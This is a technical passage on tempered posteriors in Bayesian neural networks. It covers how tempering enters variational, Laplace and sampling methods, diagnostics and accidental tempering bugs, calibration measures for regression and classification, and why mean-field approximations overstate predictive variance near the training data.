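−E_q[log p(D|w)] − E_q[log p(w)] + T × E_q[log q(w)]

The temperature now multiplies only the last term, the negative entropy of q, which rewards a broad distribution. If the prior is Gaussian with variance v, one can instead keep the KL-weighted code and change the variance to Tv.

For the weakly determined direction in the linear regression example at T = 0.1, minimising the KL-weighted objective gives a variance of 0.091, which matches the exact value for partial cooling, and minimising the entropy-weighted objective gives 0.05, which matches the exact value for full cooling.

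With many weights, the restricted family adds its own error. Mean-field variational inference ignores correlations between weights, so it can give the wrong variance at any temperature. Odgers and colleagues prove that in linear regression, full tempering multiplies the mean-field covariance by T and leaves the mean unchanged, just as it does for the exact posterior. Tempering both at the same T therefore doesn't change the ratio of their variances. Bringing the approximation closer to the exact posterior at T = 1 requires tempering only the approximation.

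Training code often averages the loss over data points instead of summing it, and the KL term then needs a weight of T/n. A common mistake is to leave the weight at 1, which sets T = n. With 50,000 training points, this warms the posterior so strongly that the result stays close to the prior.

### Laplace approximations and particles

A Laplace approximation starts from a network trained to its MAP weights. It measures the curvature H of the negative log-likelihood there, meaning its matrix of second derivatives, and adds the prior precision A to get the precision of a Gaussian. The tempered versions are

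Partial tempering: covariance (H/T + A)⁻¹

Full tempering: covariance T(H + A)⁻¹

The Python library laplace has a setting that its documentation calls the "temperature of the likelihood". The setting rescales the curvature before the code adds the prior precision, so it gives the partial form. Dividing the prior precision by T as well gives the full form.

The library centres the Gaussian on the trained weights at every temperature. That is correct for full tempering but not for partial tempering, which should also move the centre. In the regression example, changing only the temperature setting to T = 0.1 would narrow the variance but leave the mean in the weakly determined direction at 1 instead of moving it to 1.82. A consistent approximation requires retraining the network with the weight penalty multiplied by T.

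The library can also tune the prior precision after training. If a user does this separately at each temperature, the prior changes along with T, and a comparison across temperatures no longer isolates the effect of tempering.

Cheng and colleagues also temper particle methods, which train several networks together and push them apart so they spread over the posterior. Full tempering multiplies the pull towards high posterior probability by 1/T. Once the step size is rescaled, this is the same as multiplying the repulsion between networks by T. As T approaches zero, the repulsion disappears and the method becomes an ordinary deep ensemble.

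### Checking that the samples have the right temperature

Wenzel and colleagues borrow two diagnostics from molecular simulation. For K weights and no preconditioning, they are

kinetic temperature = ‖m‖²/K

configurational temperature = w·∇U(w)/K

Both should average T. The kinetic temperature is distributed as T/K times a chi-squared variable with K degrees of freedom, so for a layer with 1,000 weights at T = 1, 99% of readings should fall between about 0.89 and 1.12. The momentum's covariance is T times the preconditioning matrix. The paper omits the factor of T, so its formula is correct only at T = 1.

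They tested the diagnostics at T = 1 on two networks. ResNet-20, trained on CIFAR-10, sorts small photographs into ten classes, and CNN-LSTM sorts IMDB film reviews into positive and negative.

| Network | Preconditioning | Cyclical steps | Kinetic readings in 99% range | Average configurational temperature | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 0.94 | 88.2% |
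| ResNet-20 | no | yes | 97.7% | 1.02 | 88.5% |
| ResNet-20 | yes | no | 90.5% | 1.23 | 88.0% |
| ResNet-20 | no | no | 67.6% | 1.7 | 86.9% |
| CNN-LSTM | yes | yes | 95.4% | 0.99 | 82.0% |
| CNN-LSTM | no | yes | 76.1% | 1.01 | 51.3% |
| CNN-LSTM | yes | no | 49% | 0.99 | 74.5% |
| CNN-LSTM | no | no | 38.4% | 1.01 | 50.0% |

Without either technique, the image classifier's samples had an average configurational temperature of 1.7 instead of 1, yet its accuracy fell by little more than one percentage point. Good accuracy is therefore poor evidence of accurate sampling. Checking the configurational temperature is not enough either. For the text classifier, it stayed close to 1 in all four runs, including two in which the network did little better than guessing, and the problem was visible in the kinetic readings instead.

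Neither diagnostic can detect a mistake in the energy itself. If the code counts every data point five times, a sampler can simulate that wrong energy perfectly, and both temperatures will be 1. They will also be 1, not T, when the user tempers the likelihood inside the energy and leaves the noise at T = 1. Running the same code on linear regression, where the correct variance is known, would catch these errors. The diagnostics also can't show whether the sampler has missed entire peaks of the posterior.

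A more demanding check is to compare the samples with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which simulates similar dynamics but accepts or rejects each proposed move so as to remove the error from finite steps. HMC takes too much computation for large networks, so Wenzel and colleagues used networks with one to three layers of ten hidden units, trained on 100 data points. They ran five HMC chains and kept 2,500 samples from each. The two methods gave very similar predictions, with a symmetrised KL divergence of about 0.00001 for one layer and 0.001 for two or three.

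The HMC reference was less reliable at low temperatures. Below about T = 0.05, its convergence diagnostics worsened for the two deeper networks, and its effective sample size fell as low as 189 out of 2,500. Agreement with HMC is therefore stronger evidence at T = 1 than at T = 0.001.

The same experiment checked the whole procedure. Its labels came from a network drawn from the prior, so both samplers should have performed best at T = 1, and they did. Unlike the two diagnostics, this test can reveal a miscounted dataset. If the code counted every point five times, the best nominal temperature under partial tempering would be about 5.

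When Wenzel and colleagues generated synthetic labels from a network whose weights were drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, nearly all the labels fell into one class. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the labels barely depended on the inputs. Wenzel and colleagues therefore chose a prior that scales the weights according to the number of inputs in each layer. The rule for T = 1 holds only on average, so a single synthetic dataset can favour another temperature by chance, and using several datasets makes the test fairer.

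### Tempering by accident

Some researchers have tempered their posteriors by accident. Wenzel and colleagues surveyed earlier work and found that a 2016 sampler by Li and colleagues ran at T = 1/√n because of an implementation mistake. Zhang and colleagues describe sampling at T = 1 in their paper, but their original code inadvertently used T = 1/√50000, or about 0.0045, which is equivalent to counting each training point about 224 times. They added a study of tempering when they revised the paper.

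Such mistakes are easy to make because deep learning code usually works with the average loss. For the simple Langevin update with learning rate η on the average loss, including the prior term divided by n, the actual temperature is

T = n × (variance of the injected noise) / (2η)

At T = 1, the noise should have a standard deviation of √(2η)/√n, which is 0.002 for n = 50,000 and η = 0.1. Dividing √(2η) by n instead of √n would set T to 1/n, or 0.00002.

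Data augmentation can also change the temperature. It supplies altered copies of the training images, such as flipped or cropped versions, and some researchers count these copies as additional data. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues, 2019) multiplies the dataset size by a factor ρ. It uses ρ = 10 for CIFAR-10, counting five crop positions and two orientations, and ρ = 5 for ImageNet. The objective also weights the KL term by τ, which rises from a small value such as 0.1 to 1 during training. Even when τ reaches 1, dividing the objective by ρ gives a KL weight of 1/ρ, which is partial tempering at T = 1/10 for CIFAR-10 and T = 1/5 for ImageNet. A sampler by Heek and Kalchbrenner overcounted the data by a factor of 5 for similar reasons.

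Osawa and colleagues introduced the factor after finding that augmentation without it gave slightly worse performance and affected calibration. They add that its exact value matters little and that more theory is needed to explain the improvement. Wenzel and colleagues' analysis of augmentation instead suggests leaving the dataset size unchanged. *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022) argues that augmentation misspecifies the likelihood and that partial tempering is enough to account for this. Whichever view is right, ρ changes the posterior variance, so any report of the temperature should include it.

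### What to record with a variance

A reported variance is hard to interpret without knowing the kind of tempering and the value of T. The formula also helps, because papers can use the same symbol differently. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) writes β for 1/T, while Wenzel and colleagues use β for momentum. Cheng and colleagues give the formula for full tempering and say that they do not consider partial tempering or use augmentation. The prior variance also matters because it determines how full and partial tempering relate.

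The image experiment estimates predictive variance from 27 sampled networks. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by 27 underestimates the variance by about 4% on average, and dividing by 26 removes this bias if the samples are independent. Even then, for roughly Gaussian predictions, the estimate at a single input has a standard error of about 28%. Averaging over many test inputs reduces this error less than averaging independent estimates would, because the same 27 networks make all the predictions.

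The record should also state the dataset size used in the energy, including any augmentation factor, and whether the code sums or averages the loss. It should specify whether the variance includes observation noise and whether the temperature applies to that noise. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* does this well in its simulations. It lists its eight tempering scales, gives the noise variance as 20, and specifies that the reported variance is for the network's output without the noise. A complete entry might read: "partial tempering, T = 0.1, prior variance 1, loss summed over 50,000 images with no augmentation factor, 27 samples, weight uncertainty only".

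## Measuring held-out variance and judging confidence

Measuring predictive variance in the same way and on the same held-out inputs at each temperature shows how tempering changes the uncertainty of the predictions. Judging whether that uncertainty is too high or too low also requires the prediction errors.

### Measuring variance in regression

The procedure at each temperature has four steps.

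1. Draw S weight settings w₁, …, w_S from the tempered posterior and compute the output f(x, w_s) at every held-out input x.
2. At each input, compute the mean of the S outputs, f̄(x), and their variance, V(x) = Σ(f(x, w_s) − f̄(x))² / (S − 1).
3. Add the noise variance if the aim is to predict outcomes, not just the underlying function. If the network predicts its own noise, add the average of σ²(x, w_s) over the samples.
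4. Average the result over the held-out inputs.

Many programs divide the outcomes by their standard deviation before training. Multiplying the measured variance by the square of that standard deviation converts it back to the original units. If the outcomes had a standard deviation of 4, a measured variance of 0.05 becomes 0.8.

The variance of the weights is not a substitute for the variance of the predictions, because the two can move in opposite directions. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) trained graph neural networks with Bayesian output layers on growing amounts of data, and predictive uncertainty fell while the variance of the weights grew towards its prior value. However, the experiment varied the amount of data, not the temperature.

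### How many samples are enough

If the outputs at an input are roughly Gaussian and the samples are independent, the estimate of V(x) has a relative standard error of √(2/(S − 1)). In *Posterior Temperature Optimization in Variational Inference for Inverse Problems*, Laves, Schlaefer and colleagues (2021) divide by S instead of S − 1 when they estimate the uncertainty of reconstructed CT scans. This lowers the estimate by 10% with ten samples and 2% with fifty.

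Using few samples also biases the comparison with errors. The mean of S outputs differs from the exact posterior mean by a random amount with variance V/S, which adds to the squared error. Dividing squared errors by an estimated variance also makes the ratio too large on average, because underestimates of the variance raise the ratio more than overestimates lower it. If a model is perfectly calibrated and all its uncertainty comes from the weights, the average ratio of squared error to estimated variance should be 1, but for Gaussian outputs it is (1 + 1/S)(S − 1)/(S − 3).

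| Samples | Standard error of the variance at one input | Average ratio for a calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 1.41 |
| 50 | 20% | 1.06 |
| 200 | 10% | 1.02 |

With ten samples, a well-calibrated model looks distinctly overconfident. The bias is smaller when a known noise variance makes up most of the total.

Comparisons between temperatures can be more precise than the individual estimates. In Gaussian mean-field variational inference, each sampled weight is its mean plus its standard deviation times a random number. Using the same random numbers at every temperature removes much of the sampling error from the comparison. Successive samples from a Langevin sampler resemble one another, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of saved networks.

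### Sharpness and calibration

Average held-out variance measures sharpness, which is how narrow the predictions are. A model can be very sharp and still be wrong. McLatchie and colleagues describe the usual aim in forecasting as making the sharpest predictions that are still calibrated, meaning that outcomes fall within the predicted ranges as often as the model's probabilities imply.

The simplest check compares average predictive variance with mean squared error. When errors are measured against noisy outcomes, the variance must include the noise. For example, a weight variance of 0.02 plus a noise variance of 0.18 matches a mean squared error of 0.20. Leaving out the noise would make that error look ten times too large. If the true function is known, as in a simulation, one can compare the weight variance alone with the squared distance between the prediction and that function.

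Four other measures use the individual predictions:

- The squared standardised error is z² = e²/v, where e is the error and v the total variance at that input. It should average 1. A lower average indicates underconfidence and a higher one overconfidence.
- Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a predicted interval. Keren, Cummins and Schuller (2018), in *Calibrated Prediction Intervals for Neural Network Regressors*, call intervals calibrated when this share equals the stated probability. An overconfident network gives intervals that are too narrow, so they contain fewer outcomes than they should.
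- The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the log of the probability density that the model gave to the observed outcome. For a Gaussian prediction it is ½ log(2πv) + e²/(2v).
- The interval score is the width of an interval plus a penalty when the outcome falls outside. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the outcome misses it.

Koermer and Klein (2025), in *The Sensitivity of Variational Bayesian Neural Network Performance to Hyperparameters*, prefer the interval score to NLL because they want to know whether a model's intervals are useful in practice. Their formula sums the scores of all test points, so comparing test sets of different sizes requires dividing each sum by its number of points.

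Suppose a model has an average total variance of 0.50 at T = 1 and a mean squared error of 0.20. It is underconfident, because its variance is 2.5 times its mean squared error. If cooling lowers the variance to 0.12 and leaves the mean squared error at 0.20, the model becomes overconfident, because its mean squared error is now 1.67 times its variance. The table assumes Gaussian errors and the same variance at every input, and its middle column shows a variance that matches the errors.

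| Measure | Variance 0.50 (T = 1) | Variance 0.20 (matched) | Variance 0.12 (cooled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean z² | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| Outcomes within one standard deviation | 89% | 68% | 56% |
| Coverage of 95% intervals | 99.8% | 95% | 87% |
| NLL | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Interval score (95%) | 2.78 | 2.09 | 2.36 |

The cooled model has a better NLL and interval score than the model at T = 1, even though it is overconfident. Both scores improve as the predicted variance approaches the right value, whether from above or below. A better NLL therefore doesn't show that cooling stopped before the model became overconfident, but mean z² and coverage show whether the predicted variance is too large or too small.

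The Gaussian formula for NLL can give a misleading score when the sampled networks' predictions fall into separate groups. Suppose half the networks predict 0 and half predict 1, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, and outcomes cluster around 0 and 1 equally often. The total predictive variance of 0.26 matches the mean squared error, and the Gaussian NLL is 0.75. But the actual predictive distribution has two narrow peaks, and its NLL is −0.19. This NLL is the negative log of the average of the S networks' densities at the observed outcome.

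### The mean z² rule

If tempering multiplies the total variance by T at every input and leaves the errors unchanged, the measurements at T = 1 are enough to find the temperature with the lowest Gaussian NLL. The earlier calculation for Gaussian processes applies to any such model, and puts the minimum at

T = mean z²

with z² measured at T = 1. At that temperature, the rescaled z² averages exactly 1.

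In the example, mean z² is 0.4 at T = 1, so the best temperature is 0.4, which gives the matched variance of 0.20. The variance of 0.12 corresponds to T = 0.24, which is too cold. Every temperature between about 0.2 and 1 gives a better NLL than T = 1, but the model is overconfident at those below 0.4.

The rule uses the average of the ratios e²/v, which generally differs from the ratio of the averages when the variance differs between inputs. It also requires enough test data to estimate that average precisely. If the model is calibrated and its errors are Gaussian, mean z² has a standard error of √(2/N) for N independent test points, or about 0.045 for 1,000 points. With 1,000 points, a single outcome ten standard deviations from its prediction would add 0.1 to the average, so it is worth checking whether a few points dominate.

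### When the rule fails

Most uses of tempering keep the noise variance σ² fixed. If V is the weight variance at T = 1 and cooling multiplies only that part by T, the total variance is σ² + TV. Suppose the noise variance is 0.10 and the weight variance is 0.40, for a total of 0.50, with the same squared error of 0.20. The rule gives T = 0.20/0.50 = 0.4, which leaves a total of 0.10 + 0.16 = 0.26, still larger than the squared error. The correct temperature is 0.25. If the noise variance were 0.30 and the weight variance 0.20, no temperature would work, because the total could never fall below 0.30.

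When the variance differs between inputs, setting the derivative of the NLL to zero gives

average of [TV/(σ² + TV)] × (1 − z²) = 0

where z² now uses the total variance at temperature T. The factor in square brackets is the share of the total that comes from the weights. Inputs dominated by noise barely affect the best temperature, however poor their calibration, because tempering hardly changes their variance.

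If the noise variance is the problem, estimating it is a more direct remedy than tempering. In *On weight and variance uncertainty in neural networks for regression tasks* (2025), treating the noise variance as unknown improved squared error and interval coverage in a simulation and on a genetic dataset. Re-estimating the noise at each temperature changes both the noise variance and the variance due to weight uncertainty, so a temperature sweep should record the two separately.

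The rule can fail much more badly when tempering moves the mean. In the linear regression example with a poor prior, the true weight in the weakly determined direction is 4. At T = 1, the posterior variance is 0.5 and the expected squared error is 4.25, so mean z² is 8.5 and the rule sets T to 8.5. Partial warming to that temperature pulls the estimate further towards zero and raises the expected squared error to about 12.8. Under partial tempering, the expected NLL is lowest at about T = 0.27, because cooling weakens the pull of the prior. Even at that temperature, the expected squared error is about six times the variance.

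The rule does hold for full tempering in this example because the mean does not change. Full warming to T = 8.5 also gives a lower NLL than partial tempering at any temperature, although its squared error is still 4.25. In a network with hidden layers, even full tempering usually changes the mean prediction, because the output is not a linear function of the weights. Mean z² at T = 1 then indicates the model's confidence only at that temperature, so finding the best temperature requires measuring at several.

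### Errors that cancel across inputs

The average variance can match the average squared error even when the variance is far too high for some inputs and far too low for others. Suppose half the inputs have a variance of 0.35 and a squared error of 0.05, and the other half have a variance of 0.05 and a squared error of 0.35. Both averages are 0.20. The values of z² are 0.14 and 7, and their average of 3.57 does reveal a problem. But warming the posterior to lower that average would make the first half even more underconfident.

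Mean z² can also equal 1 when the predicted variances are wrong. For example, the predicted variance could be 0.20 everywhere while the mean squared error is 0.04 on half the inputs and 0.36 on the other half. The overall mean squared error is then also 0.20, so mean z² is exactly 1. Checking coverage at several levels can help detect this. If the errors in each half are Gaussian, about 76% of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the prediction instead of 68%, and the 95% intervals contain only 93%. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) reports coverage at one, two and three standard deviations, for which the targets are 68%, 95% and 99.7%.

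That paper also sorts predictions into bins by their stated standard deviation and compares this with the average absolute error in each bin. This would expose the first example above but not the second, in which every prediction has the same variance. Exposing the second requires grouping inputs by something else, such as their distance from the training data. Even with perfect calibration, the average absolute error for a single Gaussian outcome is only 0.80 standard deviations. Comparing variances with squared errors avoids this mismatch.

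*Statistical methods for resolving poor uncertainty quantification in machine learning interatomic potentials* (2023) shows, for models of the forces between atoms, that a calibration curve and a plot of error against stated uncertainty can each reveal faults that the other misses. An ensemble had the best overall calibration curve of the methods tested, but it was overconfident where its stated uncertainty was large. Two other methods looked well calibrated on the plot of error against stated uncertainty, but their calibration curves showed that one was systematically underconfident and the other overconfident.

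The errors can even cancel exactly. Odgers and colleagues prove that in linear regression, the ratio of mean-field to exact predictive variance averages 1 over the eigenvectors of the exact posterior covariance. With two weights, for example, the exact variances along the eigenvectors might be 0.01 and 1. If the eigenvectors lie at 45 degrees to the weight axes, the mean-field variance is about 0.0198 along both. The ratios are then 1.98 and 0.02, which average 1 even though the mean-field variance is nearly double the exact value in one direction and about one-fiftieth of it in the other.

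A single temperature cannot correct predictive variance that is too small for some inputs and too large for others. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025) instead uses a learned scaling factor that depends on the input, and interprets it as a local correction to a misspecified Bayesian posterior. This can correct the stated uncertainty, but the result no longer shows whether tempering the posterior over the weights was enough.

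### Confidence in classifiers

A classifier's confidence in a prediction is the largest class probability after averaging over the S sampled networks. The classifier is overconfident overall if its average confidence on held-out inputs is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident if it is lower.

The confidence depends on whether the networks' probabilities are averaged before or after taking the largest. Suppose one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The averaged probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so the confidence is 0.55. Averaging the networks' own confidences would give 0.85. Disagreement between networks lowers the confidence of the averaged prediction, which is how weight uncertainty affects a classifier's calibration.

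Average confidence can hide cancelling errors, just as average variance does. The usual remedy is to sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the signed gap in each bin, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose half the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8, while the rest have a confidence of 0.6 and an accuracy of 0.7. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, but the signed gaps are +0.1 and −0.1, so ECE is 0.1.

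ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so a report should include the signed gaps. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) defines the gap for a yes/no label, without bins, as the stated probability of "yes" minus the true frequency of "yes" among inputs that receive that probability. A positive gap means overconfidence when the stated probability is above one half, but the meaning of the sign reverses below one half. For example, a classifier that gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 when the true frequency is 0.1 has a positive gap, but it is underconfident in its answer, "no".

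Sampling noise also pushes ECE above zero. In a bin with 100 predictions and a true accuracy of 0.9, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.03, so the absolute gap between accuracy and confidence averages about 0.024 even with perfect calibration. Small differences in ECE between temperatures may therefore be noise.

Disagreement between the sampled networks has to be measured separately, for example as the variance of each class probability across samples, summed over classes and averaged over inputs. This variance cannot be compared directly with accuracy, because networks may agree on a probability of 0.5 for a truly random label or agree confidently on a wrong answer. It is still useful in a temperature sweep for telling whether confidence changed because the networks agreed more or because each became more certain.

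### A partial tempering sweep on images

In *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy, NLL, ECE and average confidence over a range of temperatures. They trained a network with one hidden layer on MNIST handwritten digits and a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with standard data augmentation. They trained both with Bayes by Backprop, a standard algorithm for mean-field variational inference. They averaged each prediction over 50 weight samples and the results at each setting over five training runs.

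They tempered partially, by multiplying the KL term by τp/N, where p is the number of training points and N the number of neurons. Their theory of wide networks motivates this scaling. The temperature T, as used here, is therefore τp/N, not τ. For a network with 1,000 neurons and 50,000 training images, τ = 0.02 gives T = 1.

| KL weight | Accuracy | Average confidence | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
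| Small | high | very high | low | low |
| Intermediate | starts to fall | falls faster than accuracy | between the extremes | higher |
| Large | poor | low | high | low |

ECE was low at both extremes of the KL weight. With a small weight, the networks were confident and mostly right, while a large weight kept the posterior close to the prior, so accuracy and confidence were equally low. For example, a classifier that gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 is right 10% of the time, so its ECE is zero even though it has learned nothing. The failure does show in its NLL, which is log 10, or about 2.3.

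In between, ECE rose as the KL weight increased because confidence fell faster than accuracy, leaving the classifiers underconfident. Cooling from that range improved both accuracy and calibration. Choosing the KL weight by ECE alone could have led to the useless extreme.

Their definition of NLL favours cooling somewhat. It averages the losses of the individual sampled networks, whereas the usual definition takes the negative log of the averaged probability. In the example of two disagreeing networks, if the first class is correct, the average loss is 0.86 and the loss of the averaged prediction is 0.60. Averaging the losses penalises disagreement even where averaging the probabilities improves the prediction.

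Huix and colleagues also tested the ResNet-20 on 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 photographs of house numbers, a kind of image it had not trained on. They measured the entropy of the predictions, which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes. With a very small KL weight, predictions were confident on the CIFAR-10 images, while entropy varied widely across the house numbers. Raising the weight increased entropy on both sets. At the largest weights, predictions were uncertain on both, so entropy no longer helped to distinguish them.

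### Published curves

Average confidence measures how sharp a classifier's predictions are, so the confidence curves of Huix and colleagues serve the same purpose for classification as a plot of variance against temperature does for regression. Variance plots are hard to find for trained regression networks. Recent studies that vary the temperature usually report errors or scores instead.

| Sweep | Tempering | Models and data | Repetition | Plotted against temperature |
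|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huix and colleagues | partial | mean-field networks, two image sets | 5 runs | accuracy, confidence, NLL, ECE |
| Koermer and Klein | partial, T from 0.1 to 10 | mean-field networks, two synthetic regressions | 750 fits per dataset | squared error (root mean), interval score |
| Odgers and colleagues | full | mean-field linear regression, 2 or 1,024 weights | 10,000 repetitions | NLL |
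| Cheng and colleagues | full, T from 1 to 10⁻⁷ | seven inference methods, three image sets | 3 seeds | accuracy, NLL, ECE, Brier score (root) |

The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and what happened. None of these four sweeps includes a curve of average held-out variance for a trained network. In the linear experiment by Odgers and colleagues, the curve would be a straight line, because full tempering multiplies the weight part of the variance by exactly T. *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* derives how predictive variance responds to partial cooling in linear networks with a hidden layer, but at one fixed input as the network becomes wider, with the temperature tied to the width.

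Koermer and Klein's experiment comes closest to a regression sweep with nonlinear networks. They fitted networks with one hidden layer to a cubic function of one input and a quadratic function of two, and fixed the noise variance at its true value. Smaller KL multipliers gave lower errors and better interval scores on both datasets. The intervals may have scored better because their centres moved closer to the truth, so the scores do not prove that the networks had been underconfident.

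They varied seven settings at once, including the learning rate, the width of the prior and the number of training steps. The KL multiplier alone accounted for 1% to 9% of the variation in the scores, and the learning rate alone for 12% to 23%. Including interactions with the other settings raised the multiplier's share to 18% to 46%. The effect of a poorly chosen learning rate could therefore hide the effect of temperature or be mistaken for it.

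Cheng and colleagues searched over learning rates and batch sizes separately at each temperature, keeping the settings with the best validation accuracy. This tunes every temperature for accuracy, but the training settings can then change along with T. They attribute a spike in the NLL of their Laplace approximation to this choice. Across their datasets, the Laplace approximation did well on NLL but poorly on ECE, so judging it by either measure alone would have been misleading. A variance curve from such a sweep could jump for the same reason as the NLL. Repeating the sweep with fixed training settings would show which changes come from the temperature.

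## Why mean-field approximations overestimate variance near the training data

Mean-field variational inference treats the weights as independent. Odgers and colleagues show that in linear regression this makes the posterior over the weights too narrow, as most accounts warn, but makes predictions vary too much at inputs similar to the training data. Cooling can correct this excess predictive variance, even though it narrows the weight posterior further.

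### The usual view

Suppose the exact posterior is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and call the inverse of Σ the precision matrix Λ. A mean-field Gaussian has a mean m and a separate variance s_p for each weight p. Its KL divergence from the exact posterior is, up to a constant,

½ (μ − m)′Λ(μ − m) + ½ × the sum over weights of (s_p Λ_pp − log s_p)

where Λ_pp is the p-th diagonal entry of Λ. The first term is smallest when m = μ, so the approximation has exactly the right mean. Each part of the second term is smallest at

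s_p = 1/Λ_pp

The quantity s_p is the variance weight p would have if all the other weights were known. Knowing them never increases a Gaussian variance, so s_p is at most the true variance Σ_pp.

Margossian and Saul (2023), in *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, prove that mean-field inference underestimates the variance of correlated weights in any Gaussian posterior. If every pair of weights has a correlation of 0.9, the mean-field variance of each weight approaches a tenth of the true variance as the number of weights grows. The entropy, which measures the distribution's overall spread, is also too low, but in this example the error per weight approaches zero. With non-Gaussian posteriors, they found that mean-field inference overestimated the variance of some parameters but still underestimated variance on average.

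Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul (2025) prove that when the true distribution has dependent components, an approximation that treats them as independent can match at most one of three things: the variances, the diagonal of the precision matrix, or the generalized variance, which measures the volume of the distribution. The formula for s_p matches the diagonal of the precision matrix, so it gets the variances and the generalized variance wrong.

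The usual view also holds for predictions if the inputs spread equally in all directions, which real inputs rarely do. When their mean square is 1 in every direction, the average predictive variance is the sum of the weight variances, which mean-field inference underestimates.

### Harmonic means

Let δ_q be the exact variance along the q-th eigenvector of Σ, and let w_pq be the squared component of that eigenvector along weight p. For each weight, these squares sum to one, so they can serve as the coefficients of an average. Odgers and colleagues use them to write the two variances of a weight as

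exact: Σ_pp = sum over q of w_pq δ_q

mean-field: 1/s_p = sum over q of w_pq/δ_q

The exact variance is an ordinary weighted average of the δ values. The mean-field variance is their weighted harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and then inverts the result. Small values dominate a harmonic mean, so exact variances of 0.01 and 1 in the earlier example gave a mean-field variance of 0.0198, well below their ordinary average of 0.505.

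A harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary average, so mean-field inference underestimates the variance of each weight. But a harmonic mean is also never smaller than the smallest value being averaged. Every s_p is thus at least as large as the smallest δ, and so is the mean-field variance along the corresponding eigenvector. Mean-field inference therefore cannot underestimate the variance in that direction, and usually overestimates it.

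The direction matters because the exact variance is smallest in the direction where the data are most informative. If all weights have the same prior variance, this is the first principal component of the training inputs, the direction in which they vary most. New inputs from the same source also tend to vary most in that direction.

### Why the ratios average one

As stated earlier, the ratio of mean-field to exact variance averages 1 over the eigenvectors. To prove this, let S be the diagonal matrix of mean-field variances s_p, and let P be the number of weights. The trace of ΛS (the sum of its diagonal entries) is the sum of s_p Λ_pp over the weights. Each product is 1, so the trace is P. The trace is the same in any set of perpendicular directions, and along the eigenvectors its terms are the mean-field variances divided by the exact ones. These P ratios therefore sum to P, so their average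 is 1. Odgers and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for this result.

Since the ratios are positive and sum to P, each is less than P when there is more than one weight. With two weights, the mean-field variance along an eigenvector is less than twice the exact value. With a thousand weights, it can be hundreds of times too large along one eigenvector if it is too small along most of the others.

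The same trace gives their main theorem. Suppose there are N training points, the noise variance is σ², and every weight has prior precision a. The average of x′Σx over the training inputs is the trace of X′XΣ/N. Because X′X equals σ²(Λ − aI), the two averages are

exact: (σ²/N) × (P − a tr Σ)

mean-field: (σ²/N) × (P − a tr S)

where tr is the trace. Mean-field inference makes the sum of the weight variances too small, so tr S is at most tr Σ, and the mean-field average is at least as large as the exact one. The shortfall in weight variance is thus what produces the excess variance at the training inputs.

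Neither formula depends on the outcomes, so the inequality holds even if the model is wrong, but it requires the same prior variance for every weight. The size of the excess depends on P − a tr Σ, often called the effective number of parameters, which roughly counts the directions that the data determine. If the data determine every direction well, both averages are close to σ²P/N and the excess is negligible. The excess is large when the model has many more weights than the data can determine, as modern neural networks do.

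### An example with two weights

Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and number of rooms, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.9. There are 100 training points, the noise variance is 1, and each weight has prior precision 1. The posterior precision matrix then has 101 on the diagonal and 90 off it, so the mean-field variance of each weight is 1/101, or 0.0099. The exact variance is 0.0481, almost five times as large.

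| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1): large, many rooms | 0.0105 | 0.0198 | 1.89 |
| (1, −1): large, few rooms | 0.1818 | 0.0198 | 0.11 |
| (1, 0): large, average number of rooms | 0.0481 | 0.0099 | 0.21 |
| Average over training inputs | 0.0190 | 0.0198 | 1.04 |
| Average over inputs spread equally | 0.0961 | 0.0198 | 0.21 |

The first two rows are the eigenvectors, and their ratios average 1. Large houses usually have many rooms, so the data determine the sum of the two weights well but only weakly constrain their difference. In the exact posterior, the weights have a correlation of −0.89, so if one is too high, the other is probably too low, and the errors mostly cancel for an ordinary large house. A mean-field posterior cannot represent this cancellation. It has a smaller variance for each weight than the exact posterior, but still too much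 variance in their sum and far too little in their difference.

Mean-field inference overestimates the variance by 89% at the typical input but by only 4% on average over the training inputs, because it underestimates the much larger variances of the few unusual houses. A small difference between the training and held-out data could therefore turn the average overestimate into an underestimate. The training inputs have a mean square of 0.10 in the direction of the second eigenvector. If the held-out value were above about 0.109, with the first direction unchanged, mean-field inference would underestimate the average held-out variance. For Gaussian inputs, a fresh sample of 100 houses could easily differ by that much, because the mean square has a standard error of 0.014. The theorem covers the training inputs and extends to held-out inputs only if their covariance is similar enough.

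No single temperature corrects the mean-field variance in every row. Full tempering multiplies this variance by T, so matching the exact variance requires T = 0.53 at the first input and T = 9.2 at the second. Matching the training average requires T = 0.96, which leaves the variance at both inputs almost as wrong as before.

### When all the data lie on one line

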